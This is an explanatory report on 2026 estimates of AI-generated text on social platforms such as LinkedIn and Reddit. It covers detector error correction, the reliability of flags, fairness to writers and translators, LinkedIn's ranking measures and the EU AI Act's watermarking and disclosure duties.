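A detector's flags are more often right on a platform with a lot of machine text, so anyone filtering such text first needs to know how common it is. Three large counts appeared in 2026. Pangram and GPTZero, which sell detectors, based theirs on posts that users of their tools had seen. Academic researchers made the third, using an open detector that Pangram helped to develop.

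### How much text the detectors flag

Pangram and GPTZero both offer browser extensions that score posts as the user scrolls. *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) reports that Pangram scanned about a million posts of more than 50 words for users who had agreed to share their data. It flagged 13.8% of them, and 25.7% of those over 250 words. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that GPTZero flagged 18% of posts on five platforms between July and October. The table combines GPTZero's figures with Pangram's breakdown by length, which The Decoder reproduces.

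| Platform | Pangram, 50–250 words | Pangram, over 250 words | GPTZero, all lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% | 42% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% | – |
| Facebook | – | – | 25% |
| X | 9% | 29% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% | – |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% | about 5% |
| YouTube | – | – | about 5% |

Neither sample represents a whole platform, because people who install an AI detector may see more AI text than others, or follow different accounts. The averages also depend on which sites these people visit. About a third of the posts in Pangram's sample came from LinkedIn, but LinkedIn accounted for 62% of the posts Pangram flagged. Without LinkedIn, the average would be about 8%.

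On most platforms, the detectors flagged longer posts more often. Models make long posts easy to write, but detectors may also miss more short machine-written posts. Pangram classified 98% of Reddit replies as human, and posts that started a discussion were about five times as likely to be AI-generated as replies of the same length.

The share of AI text online seems to have grown during 2026. *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that GPTZero's average rose from about 10% early in the year to 19% in July. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers LinkedIn, X and Reddit, while the second also includes Facebook and YouTube. The rise on LinkedIn alone, from about 30% in March to 42% in July, is better evidence (Bloomberg, *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown*, 2026).

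Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, took 995,629 LinkedIn posts from a commercial database instead of from users of a detector. The posts had at least 50 words and dated from June 2025 to February 2026. EditLens, the neural detector that Shan and colleagues had compared with their simple features, put 23.2% of them in its "AI-generated" class. This is lower than the firms' figures, but the posts are older and the detector is different. LinkedIn disputes the detection firms' estimates, according to Shibu (2026), in *Tired of AI Slop on Your LinkedIn Feed?*

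Little of the AI-generated text on LinkedIn seems to be political. The fifth of authors with the highest AI scores devoted 1.6% of their posts to politics, compared with 5.9% for the fifth with the lowest scores. A high count of AI-generated posts on LinkedIn is therefore poor evidence that machines are distorting political debate there.

### Correcting a count for errors

False alarms raise a count and missed machine posts lower it. Suppose that machines wrote a share $\pi$ of all posts, and that a detector catches a share $t$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the human ones. The share it flags is then

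$$q=t\pi+f(1-\pi)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the correction, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$\pi=\frac{q-f}{t-f}$$

With $t$ at 90% and $f$ at 5%, the detector would flag 5% of posts on a platform with no machine text at all. The two kinds of error cancel out when machines write a third of the posts. The uncorrected count is too high below that share and too low above it.

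Wu and colleagues also ran EditLens on 109,355 LinkedIn posts from before ChatGPT, and it classified 6.6% of them as AI-generated. Corrected for that false positive rate, the share for 2025–26 is 17.8% if EditLens catches every AI-generated post, 19.9% if it catches 90%, and 26.2% if it catches 70%. We don't know which of these is closest. Counts of AI-edited posts would be much less reliable, because EditLens classified only 42% of the pre-ChatGPT posts as human-written.

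False positives distort the estimates most where machine text is rare. If Pangram wrongly flagged 1% of human posts and missed no machine ones, the machine-written share would be 2% instead of 3% for short Reddit posts, and about 40% instead of 41% for long LinkedIn posts.

A detector's false positive rate has to be measured on text similar to the text being surveyed. Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, ran several research detectors on Reddit and YouTube comments from 2019, when hardly anyone could have used a language model to write them. They had set two of the detectors, RAIDAR and Ghostbuster, to flag 1% of the human texts in their original test data, but these two flagged between 9% and 21% of the 2019 comments.

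Ghostbuster flagged 17.3% of comments on CNN's videos in 2019 and 17.6% in 2024. If the detector catches 90% of machine text, the formula puts the machine-written share in 2024 at 0.4%, whereas an uncorrected count would put it at more than a sixth. Sampling error alone makes anything from zero to about 6% plausible. On a Republican subreddit, the share flagged by another detector, Binoculars, fell from 14.6% to 10.0%, for which the formula gives an impossible −6%. The false positive rate must have differed between the two samples, perhaps because people were discussing different subjects.

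The catch rate, $t$, is also uncertain. Detectors missed most posts by models that Dawkins and colleagues had trained on social media text, so these surveys are probably better at counting people who paste from ordinary chatbots than bots built to avoid detection.

### How often a flag is right

If a platform acts on individual flags, it needs to know what share of them are right:

$$p=\frac{t\pi}{t\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

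The table applies this to 10,000 posts, with a detector that catches 90% of machine posts and flags 5% of human ones. A detector using Shan and colleagues' 14 simple features did about that well on fully generated text.

| | 2% machine-made | 40% machine-made |
|---|---|---|
| Machine posts flagged | 180 | 3,600 |
| Machine posts missed | 20 | 400 |
| Human posts flagged | 490 | 300 |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 92% |

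The same detector's flags could therefore be mostly wrong on short Reddit posts and mostly right on long LinkedIn posts. For 92% of its flags on Reddit to be correct, it could flag no more than about 0.15% of human posts.

The detector flags 5% of human posts on both platforms, so people who write their own posts can be wrongly flagged even when a high share of all flags are correct. Someone who writes 20 posts has a 64% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. If the errors depend on writing style instead, most people would never be wrongly flagged, but a few would be flagged constantly.

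### What a mistake costs the writer

Let $B$ be the benefit of acting against a machine post and $C$ the harm of doing the same to a human one. On average, acting does more good than harm if

$$\frac{C}{B}<\frac{p}{1-p}$$

When 27% of flags are right, acting on them is worthwhile only if the harm of a mistake is less than about 0.37 times the benefit of a correct decision. When 92% are right, the harm can be up to about 12 times the benefit. A flag can therefore justify a mild measure on a platform where it wouldn't justify a severe one.

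A writer whose text is wrongly flagged loses the whole audience if the platform removes the text, but only part of it if the platform ranks the text lower. However, the writer may never find out about a lower ranking, and so be unable to appeal, unless the platform sends a notice.

A post labelled as AI-generated stays up, but some readers treat the label as a reason not to read it. Bloomberg quotes a software engineer who uses a detection tool on LinkedIn and won't open the posts it flags. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which people rated news headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. A false label can therefore damage a writer's credibility as well as their reach.

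Human review delays a decision but helps only if the reviewer has better evidence than the detector. Suppose reviewers are right 61% of the time about both human and machine posts, like the people Dawkins and colleagues tested on ordinary GPT-4o, and their errors are unrelated to the detector's. If they checked the 670 flags on the platform with 2% machine text, they would confirm 110 correct flags and 191 wrong ones, raising the share of correct flags only from 27% to about 37%. Reviewers would do better with other evidence, such as the account's history or an earlier draft.

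### People who edit or translate with AI

Someone might write an opinion in Portuguese and have a chatbot translate it into English. The opinion is the writer's own, but nearly all the English words come from the model. If a detector correctly identified the translation as machine text, a filter would hide a real person's view, and a more accurate detector would make this happen more often.

Shan and colleagues' feature classifier flagged far fewer heavily edited human texts than EditLens did. It would therefore better suit a platform that wants to find bots, while EditLens would better suit one that wants to limit all AI-assisted writing.

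Filtering may affect authors in some countries more than others. On EditLens's scale from 0 to 1, Wu and colleagues found average scores of 0.589 for authors in Brazil, 0.519 in Pakistan and 0.513 in India, against 0.492 in the United States and 0.480 in Britain. Authors in the first three countries may use AI more, perhaps to write in a second language. The detector may also give higher scores to text in other languages, or to English by non-native writers, a problem that some earlier detectors had. Scoring posts from before ChatGPT separately for each country could help distinguish these explanations.

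According to TechRadar's *It's ok to use AI to help you write*, LinkedIn says it accepts AI assistance as long as posts represent the writer's own voice and perspective. That is a sensible aim, but neither a diversity statistic nor a neural detector measures whose perspective a text represents.

### False majorities and silenced speakers

The main argument for filtering is that machine posts can make an opinion look more popular than it is. CASA's article on AI swarms raised this concern, and Dutta and colleagues ask how anyone could know that a surge of enthusiasm for a candidate isn't artificial. Spero, who heads Pangram, made a more everyday complaint to 404 Media, that AI content is "a tax on readers' time".

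Suppose 100 people comment on a proposal, half of them in favour, and someone adds 50 machine comments in favour. The table shows the apparent support with different filters. The last row has no machine comments.

| Situation | Comments in favour |
|---|---|
| No filter | 67% |
| Filter catches 90% of machine comments and flags 5% of human ones | 53% |
| Filter catches 13% and flags 1% | 65% |
| No machine comments, but the filter flags 18% of people in favour and 11% of those against | 48% |

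A filter that makes many errors can therefore still restore a fairly accurate picture of opinion if its false alarms affect both sides equally. It does little if the operator uses a model whose text detectors rarely recognise. The third row shows this case, using the lowest catch rate from Dawkins and colleagues. If false alarms affect one side more, the filter itself distorts the apparent balance of opinion.

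The unequal rates in the last row come from running RAIDAR on 2019 comments from a Democratic and a Republican subreddit. Dutta and colleagues conclude that detectors tend to flag liberal comments more often than conservative ones, but their results are less consistent than that, since Ghostbuster flagged 13% of the Democratic comments and 18% of the Republican ones. A bias that varies between detectors can still cause harm, because a platform would probably use only one or two of them.

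The evidence about subject matter is stronger. Ghostbuster flagged 27% to 30% of 2019 YouTube comments about LGBTQ+ people, compared with 17% to 21% of other comments on the same channels. RAIDAR showed a smaller gap in the same direction. The result shows that a filter could reduce discussion of a subject. It doesn't show how often the detectors flag LGBTQ+ writers, because the comments were grouped by subject, not by author.

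Dutta and colleagues therefore warn that filters could remove legitimate voices, and they consider the detectors they tested unready for real use. That judgment shouldn't be extended to every detector, since Pangram and GPTZero had much lower error rates in other tests.

Filtering could also make readers suspicious of honest writers. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged a message and its sender more harshly when they believed AI had helped write it. Readers are poor at recognising machine text, so they will also suspect some people who wrote every word themselves.

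### What platforms do

LinkedIn has mostly chosen to rank posts lower instead of removing them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* that in July the company replaced its own rewriting tool with a proofreader and added the button. Users clicked it more than a million times in about two weeks. Kitson (2026) says in *LinkedIn says it has reduced AI slop by 40%* that LinkedIn has not disclosed exactly what effect a report has.

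CNN's *Even LinkedIn is getting tired of your AI-written posts* (2026) describes LinkedIn's filtering system as it stood in October. A team of mostly former journalists and social media experts helps train a model on examples of authentic and useful posts. Posts that the model flags as low-quality AI content are less likely to spread beyond the author's direct connections. Another team advises prominent users on how to sound more like themselves. LinkedIn still accepts AI assistance, but posts that nobody has edited or personalised are less likely to reach a wide audience.

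In November LinkedIn extended this approach to comments. *LinkedIn cracks down on AI-generated comments* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that suspected AI comments now rank lower and that views of them fell by more than 20% in testing.

LinkedIn claimed 94% accuracy in early tests but gave no false positive data, according to The Next Web, so its figures don't show how many people it wrongly suppresses. If 40% of the test posts were AI slop, 94% accuracy could mean that the system missed 15% of them and flagged no other posts, or that it caught all of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the other posts.

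LinkedIn also reports a 40% fall in views of AI slop. This figure covers only posts that LinkedIn's own system classifies as slop, and TechSpot points out that the company hasn't said whether the total amount of AI content is falling. GPTZero's 42% figure doesn't contradict the claim, because GPTZero counts each post once, however many people see it, and a post can be AI-generated without meeting LinkedIn's definition of slop.

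LinkedIn's ranking rules counteract an incentive to use AI. Wu and colleagues found that when an author's AI score for a post was 0.1 higher than usual, the post received 1.5% more reactions and comments. If that relation holds across the whole scale, a post with the maximum score would receive about 16% more than one with the minimum. The association came mostly from length and fewer links. AI may not be the cause, since authors may also use it more for posts they care about. But readers evidently don't avoid unlabeled posts with high AI scores.

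### Disclosure duties in Europe

Disclosure by the people who make or publish machine text could reduce the need to guess. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. According to Ropes & Gray, this was the only extension for Article 50, although the amendment that granted it also postponed other parts of the Act. A code of practice, which Addleshaw Goddard (2026) describes as voluntary, sets out how companies can meet these duties.

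Providers can mark text with a watermark, a hidden pattern in the model's word choices that a matching program can find. A watermark gives more direct evidence of machine origin than a diversity statistic because it is added on purpose. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark Claude's text, and that experts reject claims that watermarks make AI writing worse.

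Separately, those who publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The marking duty also exempts tools that only assist with standard editing. These exceptions protect many people who use AI to improve their own writing, but they leave much AI-assisted text without a visible label.

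The law is unlikely to expose a covert campaign. Its operator can ignore the duty to disclose, run an open model without a watermark, or have another program reword watermarked text. Platforms would need other evidence to find such posts, and a missing watermark wouldn't show that a person wrote a post.

### Human writing that resembles model text

Diversity statistics would also become less useful if people started writing like models. Sourati and colleagues review evidence that stylistic variety has been falling on Reddit and in scientific writing as the use of language models spreads. Reddit texts have also lost some of the markers that used to reveal a writer's personality, demographic group or psychological state.

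This could happen without any change in how people write unaided, if more of the texts are written or revised by a model. Sourati and colleagues argue that habits can change too. People tend to match the tone of those they communicate with, so even someone who only reads and answers AI text might pick up its style. They also cite evidence that voice assistants lead some users to soften their accents. But we can't tell how much of the decline on Reddit comes from changed habits and how much from direct use of AI, because we don't know which posts people wrote unaided. Essays written under supervision, or recordings of ordinary conversation, would be a better test.

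Even a partial shift in human writing towards machine writing could greatly increase false alarms. If the average MATTR of the people in Kendro and colleagues' essay data moved a quarter of the way towards GPT-4.5's, and the spread stayed the same, the threshold that now flags 1% of people would flag about 6%. In large collections, human texts would resemble one another more, which would lower their variety towards that of machine text.

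Corrected estimates of prevalence would also become less reliable, because the correction often uses a false positive rate measured on text written before ChatGPT. If EditLens now wrongly flagged 10% of human LinkedIn posts instead of 6.6%, and caught 90% of machine ones, the corrected share of AI-generated posts would be about 16% instead of 20%. Researchers can't detect such a change by testing the detector on the old posts.
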